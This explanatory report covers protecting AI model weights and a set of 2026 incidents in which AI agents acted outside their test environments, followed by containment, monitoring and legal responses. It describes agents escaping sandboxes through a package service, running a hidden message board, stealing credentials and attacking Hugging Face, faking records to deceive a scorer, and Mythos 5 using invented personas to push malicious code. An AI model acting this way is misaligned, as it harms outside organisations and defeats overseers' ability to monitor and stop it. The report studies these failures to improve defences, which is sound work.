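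Chips that keep weights encrypted outside a protected area are already on sale, but their protection has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and that vendors do not claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks. The weights must also be readable somewhere inside the chip during a calculation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

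Anthropic has published principles for running models inside such hardware. *Tessera* (2026) presents a design for protecting weights on the smaller chips in local devices. Manufacturers would still have to install each device's identity securely, and the design does not cover attacks that measure a chip's power use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests memory that erases itself when someone tampers with it, and enclosures that detect attempts to open them. Adapting these to AI hardware may take substantial work.

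The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protected computing fourth among priorities for AI security, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Nobody has yet built such a module to the standard they want. The drawbacks include years of chip development, dependence on a few manufacturers, and the risk that a fault in the protection stops legitimate work. A developer would also have to guard the keys for as long as the model remained dangerous, because a thief could store the encrypted file and decrypt it if the keys leaked later.

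If the keys stay safe, encryption protects the public as well as the developer, because nobody can use an unreadable copy of the model to write malware.

### Marks that identify a stolen copy

A developer can also add a forensic watermark to its model, a hidden pattern in the weights that proves where they came from if they are stolen. If each copy has a different pattern, the developer can also tell which copy leaked, and so which team or supplier to investigate.

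Brown and colleagues compared three defences against the theft of weights and found watermarks particularly attractive because they were effective and cheap. Researchers have worked on watermarks since at least 2017, but frontier developers have not publicly shown that one survives a real theft, in which the thief has a reason to try to remove it.

A mark does not change what the stolen model can do. It is most useful against a company that wants to sell the model openly, because a court might order the company to hand over its weights for inspection and stop using them. The court may be unable to enforce such an order against a foreign competitor. A criminal group has no lawful business for a court to close, and finding the mark in a model on its computers would mainly confirm what investigators already suspected.

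### What a thief still needs

If the thief gets readable weights, computing power limits how widely they can use them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that strong export controls on AI chips, together with very strong security for weights, might preserve the American lead in AI. The controls would still be useful if the security failed, because a country that stole a model but had a tenth as many chips as its developer could run only about a tenth as many copies at the same speed.

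The shortage would matter most for work that requires running many copies of the model, such as automated AI research. It would hardly hinder a group that needs one copy for a single attack, and neither would the cost of running a stolen model.

The thief also needs people who can set up the model and keep it running. This requirement may stop an amateur, but a rival developer already employs such people. A capable model can also help with the work once it is running, so this barrier will probably weaken as models improve.

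### How value and danger change with time

A stolen model loses value as methods improve. At the pace RAND reported for 2012 to 2023, a developer could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing power. If progress is faster now, stolen models lose value faster too.

A slow theft is also worth less because the developer's lead is temporary. Suppose a rival could build an equally good model in 12 months. A theft that takes one day saves the rival almost the whole year, while one that takes 200 days saves about five and a half months. If the theft takes more than a year, the rival gains nothing from using the stolen model.

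The danger to the public changes differently over time, because it depends on how well people can defend themselves against what the model can do. A model that finds flaws in software becomes less dangerous as companies repair those flaws, perhaps with the help of newer models, though old equipment that nobody updates stays vulnerable. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon becomes less dangerous only when societies have better vaccines, detection and control of materials, which can take years.

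The extra danger from a theft may end sooner if a developer publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download. If this happens a year after the original model appears, a thief who needed one day to steal the original would have had exclusive use of a dangerous tool for nearly a year, while one who needed 200 days would have had it for less than six months. After that, the stolen copy adds little danger, although the total danger may be greater because everyone has access to such a model. But if the published model was trained without the most dangerous material, the stolen one could keep adding danger for much longer.

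Delay is also less reliable when the stolen model can do AI research. A thief with enough chips could use it to develop a better model, and would then no longer depend on a copy that was going out of date. Limiting the thief's computing power matters most in this case, because computing power determines how many copies of the model can do research at once.

A developer may consider its security successful if thieves get only an outdated model, but the public benefits from the delay only if someone uses the time to prepare. A developer that detects a slow theft can tell software companies which flaws its model can find, so that they can fix them before the copy is complete. It may prefer to say nothing, as OpenAI did after the 2023 intrusion, and the people at risk would then not know they had time to prepare.

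## AI systems that acted outside their test environments in 2026

In 2026 several AI models attacked other people's computers over the internet, nearly always while somebody was testing how well they could hack.

The first case to become public involved an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to the system card, the technical report released with the model in April, a tester told the model to try to leave its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. In the later cases, nobody had asked the models to leave their test environments.

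### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident began inside OpenAI's research network. The company was training and testing models as agents, separate copies that each work on their own task. Many of the agents had no internet access, and most were not supposed to communicate with one another, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows how the agents used this service to exchange messages and then to get out of the network.

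| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried and failed to reach the internet for files that a task required | No reaction reported |
| 12 May | Left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file | No reaction reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | At about this time, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
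| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service | An alert led staff to a hacking test, which they allowed to continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No reaction reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and data sets | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
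| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | Took control of a research cluster at OpenAI | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the test and, a day later, to connect its agents with the break-in |

The alert of 27 June was the clearest missed chance. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. In each task, a model has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. Staff also found that the agents were exchanging messages through the package service. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

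By then two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, one in late May and one in June. But the leaders who handled the service's failure in July did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the episode as a security fault, blocked the known weaknesses and reported one to the software's maker. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the messages. Agents used the rebuilt service to reach the internet again less than two days after it came online.

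On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that somebody had left in a public data set, and it posted them for the other agents. Early the next day, agents got a Hugging Face server to return confidential data. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands on one of the company's servers, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in 55 days after the first unapproved internet access in May. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in and 22 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test. Agents had been back on the internet for 11 days when that second alert came. Hugging Face shut them out about two days after they first took its data, while OpenAI took eight days to notice anything wrong. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

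Even on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

Stopping the test in June might not have been enough unless OpenAI had also worked out what the agents were doing and why. The company interrupted its hacking tests after the failure of 4 July, but the trouble resumed as soon as the tests did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That system was not running on these tests, and the estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI improved the system using what it had learned from the incident.

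### The damage at the two companies

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers and took complete control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied some private data and put part of it in public data sets. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a change to the company's code, but the proposed change never reached the company's products.

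The attack also affected other organisations. The agents took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and launched part of the attack from there. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts, each on a different outside service, that its models had used during the incident with logins they found in public. The models stored stolen data in one of these accounts.

OpenAI's package service failed, and agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. Staff had to rebuild the cluster and remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The company locked away the weights of the model most responsible and suspended part of the training of its next models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on its products.

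### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spend six days at its offices studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. About 95 per cent of the participants ran on an internal research model trained for persistence and teamwork. The rest ran on OpenAI's publicly sold model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual filters against hacking.

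The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the test's scorer worked, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. OpenAI had first said, in July, that they broke in to get the test's solutions. But within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit the flags, because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this check. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check and they could have submitted the flags at once.

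Some agents also ran risky experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined the attack.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some called it unethical. One nonetheless concluded: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Others were inconsistent about what they objected to. For example, one agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a data set because that would be manipulating a real person, but the attack on Hugging Face's servers went on. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

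About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. These were small trials of a way to deceive the automatic scorer, and the investigators found little sign that agents were trying to hide from people. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available to its scorers or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the altered records in METR's transcripts, unless the two are describing different logs. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues listed protected logs among the requirements for an AI container. If agents can rewrite their own records, a developer has less evidence for an investigation.

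OpenAI set the investigation's dates and scope, which left out the company's response and whatever happened after 13 July. The three investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. One reader of *Brief independent investigation* on the forum Less Wrong argued that because of this power and OpenAI's control over future access, nobody should call the report independent. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. It stated that the text pointed out every removal that was important to its conclusions. The report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, so the company is unlikely to have hidden the worst of the agents' behaviour.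 It gives no evidence of whether OpenAI handled the warnings well, because the investigators had agreed not to examine that.

### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

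All six incidents took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for Anthropic. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. It therefore didn't have to bypass any barrier to get online, and it treated the real computers it found as part of the exercise.

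In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that had the same name as a real company's website. It broke into the real company in four separate runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

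Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. It had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network.

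An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own after identifying the target as real.

Two of the three organisations had not noticed the incidents until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic could not reach the third at first. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so some had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed some transcripts, including the record of this break-in, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

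Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that made 100,000 such runs could expect about four break-ins, so a break-in is likely over a year of testing even though it is very unlikely in any single test. Checking a small sample of transcripts would probably miss all the break-ins.

### The British test with deliberate access

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. AISI had deliberately connected the exercise to the internet, because a human attacker would have a connection, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

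In the worst sequence, which began on 25 July, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

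The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found that no harm had resulted in the outside world, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

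In October, AISI followed up on the incident by putting Mythos 5 into simulated copies of the original test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. That conclusion is true in a simulated copy, which makes this kind of experiment hard to interpret. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but less often.

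Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarised it as finding severe overreach and dishonesty. Both organisations considered Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about why newer models did better. The two explanations were that training had improved the models, or that the models were better at recognising a test, in which case their good behaviour might not carry over to real work.

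### The incidents compared

| Incident | The boundary | Did the weights leave? | Who noticed | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Broken, on a tester's instructions | None reported | The researcher who received its message | Nobody, as far as is known |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Broken, through unknown software flaws | None reported | Hugging Face first; OpenAI about a week later | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and other account holders; OpenAI |
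| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Missing by mistake | No | Anthropic, up to seven months later | At least three outside organisations |
| AISI's July test | Absent by design | None reported | The maintainer, who refused the code; AISI's security team | Mainly the people whom the agents tried to deceive |

No copy of any of these models is known to be running outside its developer's control, so the people in charge could end each incident by stopping the runs, but only once they knew about it. Excluding the Mythos Preview incident, in which the tester had asked the model to break out, they noticed only the AISI incident within days of its start.

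### Why the models did it

OpenAI's first explanation was that its models were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions for ExploitGym. The test's flaws support this. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks could only give up or cheat, and they rarely gave up.

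But a narrow wish for a high score doesn't explain why an agent would wreck its own task to help others. OpenAI's later analysis suggests the cause was training, which had rewarded agents for cheating, probing the systems around them and working together through improvised channels. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the set-up to copy the original and received a high score. Serious cases of this kind became more common as training went on. The agents in July may have been repeating habits that had been rewarded before, whether or not they helped with the task at hand.

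Anthropic tested a similar idea. It trained a large model on 80 faulty tasks that a model could cheat on, all taken from the company's real training. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before the extra training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. This is better evidence of a cause than a review of old transcripts, because Anthropic changed the training and saw the behaviour change. But another AI model simulated all the targets, so the experiment can't show how often such a model would attack real ones.

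Anthropic explained its own incidents partly by motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to keep believing what suits its task, as in the argument from the year 2026. It is less clear that this explains Opus 4.7's behaviour, since its prompt said there was no internet. Motivated reasoning can't explain much of the OpenAI incident, where agents recognised that Hugging Face was a real company with no part in the test. In the October experiments, Mythos 5 attacked even where it acknowledged the harm when asked, which suggests that a model's stated belief may not control its behaviour. Someone monitoring a model's reasoning should therefore not be reassured when the model writes that its targets are simulated.

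Faulty set-up contributed to every incident except the one a tester requested. OpenAI set impossible tasks, and Irregular's environment had a connection nobody had checked. AISI gave some agents a faulty prompt that made the exercise look unsolvable by legitimate means. It also hadn't told them what they were forbidden to do online, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. By contrast, OpenAI said its model had used the internet in ways the prompt prohibited, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*.

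Better test set-ups would probably have prevented most of the harm, but the models' behaviour was also at fault. In some of AISI's runs, agents attacked outsiders even though they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a company was real, while the research model stopped in a similar situation. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to model misalignment, but by the end of August it blamed both. Faulty set-ups explain how the models reached outsiders, but training is the more likely reason they continued.

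Such failures also happened outside hacking tests. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Whether to call it an escape

*Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, called the OpenAI case the first publicly known incident of models escaping their test environment. It evidently didn't count Mythos Preview, which had been told to try to escape. When Anthropic announced its own incidents, Nolan wrote in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (2026) that the models had broken out of a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic replied in August that they had no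 need to "hack out" of anything. AISI also said its incident was not an escape, since AISI had provided the internet connection and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox.

All the models acted on outside systems while their weights stayed in place, but only Mythos Preview and OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier. Whether the others "escaped" depends on whether the term requires defeating one. Calling an incident an "escape" puts the blame on the model, while calling it a "misconfiguration" puts it on the people who set up the test. A developer with a reputation for safe models may prefer "misconfiguration". The word is accurate in Anthropic's case, but it leaves out that Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company and continued.

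Dubach makes a related complaint in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, arguing that the agents' roughly 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days do not amount to a "rogue AI". Dubach wants readers to distinguish what the models did, what the systems around them allowed, and what Hugging Face confirmed. These distinctions are useful for finding causes, but they make little difference to Hugging Face, which had to replace its stolen credentials either way.

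The incidents seem very unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew it was involved, and a government body discovered the British incident. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off how powerful the models were.

### Who paid

The developers chose to run these tests and stood to gain from the results. Hugging Face, the Modal customer, the three organisations in Anthropic's first report and the maintainer in the British case had no say in the tests, but they lost private data and credentials or had to spend time dealing with an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic lost research time and some reputation, but no known customer data. They could also limit their losses more easily by pausing their own work, while the organisations their models attacked had to find out what an intruder had seen.

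Outsiders also did much of the defending. Hugging Face detected the agents and shut them out before OpenAI knew of the attack, and used open-source AI models to reconstruct what they had done. The package registry's automatic checks removed Mythos 5's malicious package after an hour, long before Anthropic knew of it. In the British case, a member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it only in an isolated environment. But nobody warned most of the organisations in Anthropic's incidents until the company searched for such cases.

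## Limiting the damage when an AI system escapes: changes since July 2026

Agents first took data from Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, and OpenAI didn't notice anything wrong until eight days later. Anthropic took up to seven months to find the break-ins by its own models. By the end of August, both companies had published changes to how they confine and monitor their models. Some make it harder for a model to reach other people's computers, and others should shorten the time it has to do damage if it gets there.

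### Barriers that do not share a weakness

An agent could make OpenAI's internal package service fetch things from the internet. On 9 July, an agent took control of the machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to go online. The company's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the package service.

OpenAI's technical report describes a new design based on the assumption that an intruder or an agent may take over any single program, service or machine. Risky code must now run inside virtual machines, which imitate a computer in software and isolate the code from the real machine. Two separate sets of network controls restrict this code, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster of machines it runs on, so an agent that gets past the first is still restricted by the second.

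OpenAI also removed the package service from this research environment, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can reach. High-risk work has no direct or indirect route to the internet except a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web material. Other research can use that service to fetch live pages, but only with case-by-case approval. OpenAI also checks for data leaving through the remaining connections.

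Another control prevents programs from changing their own network boundaries. In July, agents that had taken over a research cluster created new gateways in OpenAI's cloud systems, which may have exposed part of the company's internal network to the internet. This control protects the project from outside intruders and outsiders from the agents.

The limits on outgoing traffic also protect both OpenAI and outsiders, because an attack on an outsider's server and a stolen copy of the weights may leave through the same connection. Isolating research machines from one another mainly protects OpenAI.

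### From alarm to pause

Before July, OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning mostly when employees used agents to write code. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of frontier models, and wants to cover all work in which a model can use tools. The monitors look for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

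The new rule reverses the choice staff made in June, when an alert led them to a hacking test and they let it continue. Under the rule, they would have needed proof of a false alarm to let the test continue. The need for proof matters more than the number of minutes, because in June they had two weeks before the break-in.

A faster response would have mattered more on 19 July, when agents read 956 stored secrets in the five and a half hours before staff began to stop them. The two new time limits total one hour. If the agents had read at a steady pace, they would have read about 170 secrets in that time.

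In late August, OpenAI was still developing tools to find and halt tests throughout the company by type of work, agent or task, and a way to end a test automatically if nobody answered a page. Until these exist, the 30-minute rule depends on someone being able to find everything that needs stopping.

The company is also writing down which kinds of model behaviour staff must report to senior colleagues, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. A monitor helps little unless its alerts reach people who understand them and have the authority to act. In July, the leaders in charge had not heard of the agents' message board.

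### What a backward-looking estimate can show

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such an estimate can show that the agents' records contained warning signs in time, and that the current monitor detects them. This is a useful minimum test, because a monitor that missed an incident its designers had already studied would be hard to trust. A day would also have been enough time to act, even at the pace of 19 July.

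But the estimate does not show how often the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 agents a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff would get 50 false alarms a day, which would take 25 hours to investigate if each took the full half-hour. People who deal with that many may start to dismiss alarms too quickly.

Old records also cannot show what the staff would have done. In June, an early alert did not lead them to stop the test. OpenAI's estimate therefore supports a claim about detection, but the claim that the attack would not have happened also depends on the pause rule working as written.

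The company had also studied this incident closely before making the estimate, so the result is weaker evidence about incidents that unfold differently. A fairer trial would use records that nobody had consulted when improving the monitor, with harmless runs mixed in. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. The failures these probes find would be worth publishing, because they would show what the system misses when its designers do not already know the answer.

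### Anthropic's hardening since April

Anthropic began a large security effort three months before the summer's disclosures. In early April its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that older monitoring could not handle.

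The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left model training to help. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic reports that fewer people and automated accounts have permanent access to systems containing model weights or customer data, and that its computing clusters block all outgoing traffic unless someone has approved it. Internal services have to verify each other's identity before they communicate, which makes it harder for an intruder in one service to move to another. The company also says it retired some services that many of its systems had shared and improved its ability to detect unexpected activity on its machines.

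These measures protect the project from thieves and protect outsiders from agents running on Anthropic's own computers. They did not protect the organisations that Claude attacked from Irregular's test environment. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by other companies. It watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

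After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a classifier to monitor them. If a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to leave it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, then ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's rule gives people half an hour to judge an alarm, whereas Anthropic's classifier stops the model before a person judges the alarm. Stopping first suits a test, where a mistaken stop loses one run, but it would be more disruptive in a service customers rely on.

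Anthropic also moved its riskier internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and had unreleased models search those sandboxes for weaknesses. A review of recent internal tests found no case in which a model broke out of the company's own sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find faulty settings that models had used, though none had led to damage outside the sandbox. The company was still fixing them at the end of August.

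### Conditions for outside testers

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to accept a set of conditions. By default, tests must run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside it. The tester must verify this setup before every evaluation. In the tests with Irregular, a misunderstanding about internet access had gone unnoticed for months.

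Before the main test, the organisation should have the model look for a way out of its sandbox, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it finds one. The trial should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester also has to confirm that the exercise has a legitimate solution, which OpenAI had not done for ExploitGym.

Testers must state in the prompt which targets and actions the exercise allows. Anthropic wants them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the model finds a connection. A model that was told it had no access may treat the internet it has found as part of a simulation.

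An OpenAI experiment suggests that such instructions can greatly reduce how often a model attacks systems outside its task. With the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products, the rate of these attacks during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. The results are preliminary and come from one test. OpenAI also changed the instructions and the software together, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave some attacks, so a developer still needs a barrier in addition to the instructions.

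Finally, the tester has to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and stop the exercise if the model goes beyond what the prompt allows. For tests that need a live connection, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that does this.

Most of these conditions protect outsiders, who had no say in the tests. The conditions do not apply to ordinary customers, whose models come with the usual safeguards. In August Anthropic was still preparing similar practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards. Testers commit to the conditions, but Anthropic has not described how it would detect a violation.

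### Changes to the models themselves

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who studied the July attack think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both companies are therefore also trying to train models that are less inclined to attack outsiders.

OpenAI is adding training examples about unauthorised access and harm to third parties, and penalising misconduct in more of its training runs. It is also setting thresholds at which staff must correct a model during training or immediately contain it.

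Anthropic had tried to deal with this problem before the summer. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks as faulty, including some that rewarded cheating and some that did not work. It returned the flagged tasks to training only after repairing them.

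Some faulty tasks still got through, sometimes because a human reviewer had dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in June with a live test. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

### When a system has already acted outside

A developer whose agents are attacking somebody can stop the run, but OpenAI's experience shows that this may take longer than expected. After the alert of 19 July, the company ended its active ExploitGym tests, then blocked the test from running at all. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible and secured their weights. Six days later it found another version from the same family still in light use. It moved the weights to restricted storage, deleted the other copies it could find and began replacing the encryption keys.

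Stopping a model also leaves in place whatever it has built. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders rebuilt the cluster and also had to disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

Revoking stolen passwords and keys stops an agent from using them to get into systems. But OpenAI could revoke only its own credentials, and Hugging Face had to replace the ones that gave access to its systems. A developer that finds someone else's credentials in its agents' files therefore needs to tell the owner quickly.

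Preserved evidence made that warning possible. The agents had stored stolen material in an account on an outside service, and OpenAI kept copies of the files before removing them from public view. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among them and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same account and the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies could then tell that they were investigating the same break-in. If OpenAI had deleted the files without copying them, it might have taken much longer to learn whom its agents had harmed.

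Hugging Face had already defended itself by then, so the warning helped explain the attack but not stop it. None of these steps had to deal with a copy of the model running elsewhere. The last column of the table covers the hypothetical case in which the weights had left.

| Step | What it limits | If the weights had left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Further action by agents on the developer's machines | Fails: the outside copy keeps running |
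| Lock the weights away | Reuse of the model inside the company | Fails: the outside copy stays usable |
| Revoke credentials | Access through passwords and keys already stolen | Still works for those, but the copy can look for others |
| Warn those affected | Damage to people who can still protect themselves | Still works, but the developer may not know whom the copy will attack next |
| Preserve evidence | Uncertainty about what happened and who needs help | Covers events before the departure, but not what the copy does later |

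Once a copy of an AI system has escaped, the developer depends on other people to find it. The developer should lock away the original weights rather than destroy them, because researchers can study them to learn what the copy can do.

### Duties to secure, report and audit

Developers adopted all these reforms voluntarily and can reverse them. Laws and government agreements also impose some duties, but most of them predate the summer's incidents, and they fit those incidents poorly.

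California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the security of unreleased model weights. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not require an outside audit.

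Its definition of an incident is narrow. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if it fell into the deception category. The reporting duty is mainly for outsiders, while the security duty protects them and the project.

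Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to meet their compulsory duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories promise to protect these models' weights against insiders and non-state attackers, and generally to let independent evaluators examine the models.

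They also promise a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes a model copying out its own weights. This definition suits an escape better than California's because nobody has to be injured first. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026, just after the break-in. The code protects both the project and outsiders, but it is less clear how far it applies to a research model that a developer never puts on the market.

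**The AI Kill Switch Act** (H.R. 9917), a proposed US law, would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if their operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Operators would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Operators could appeal, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

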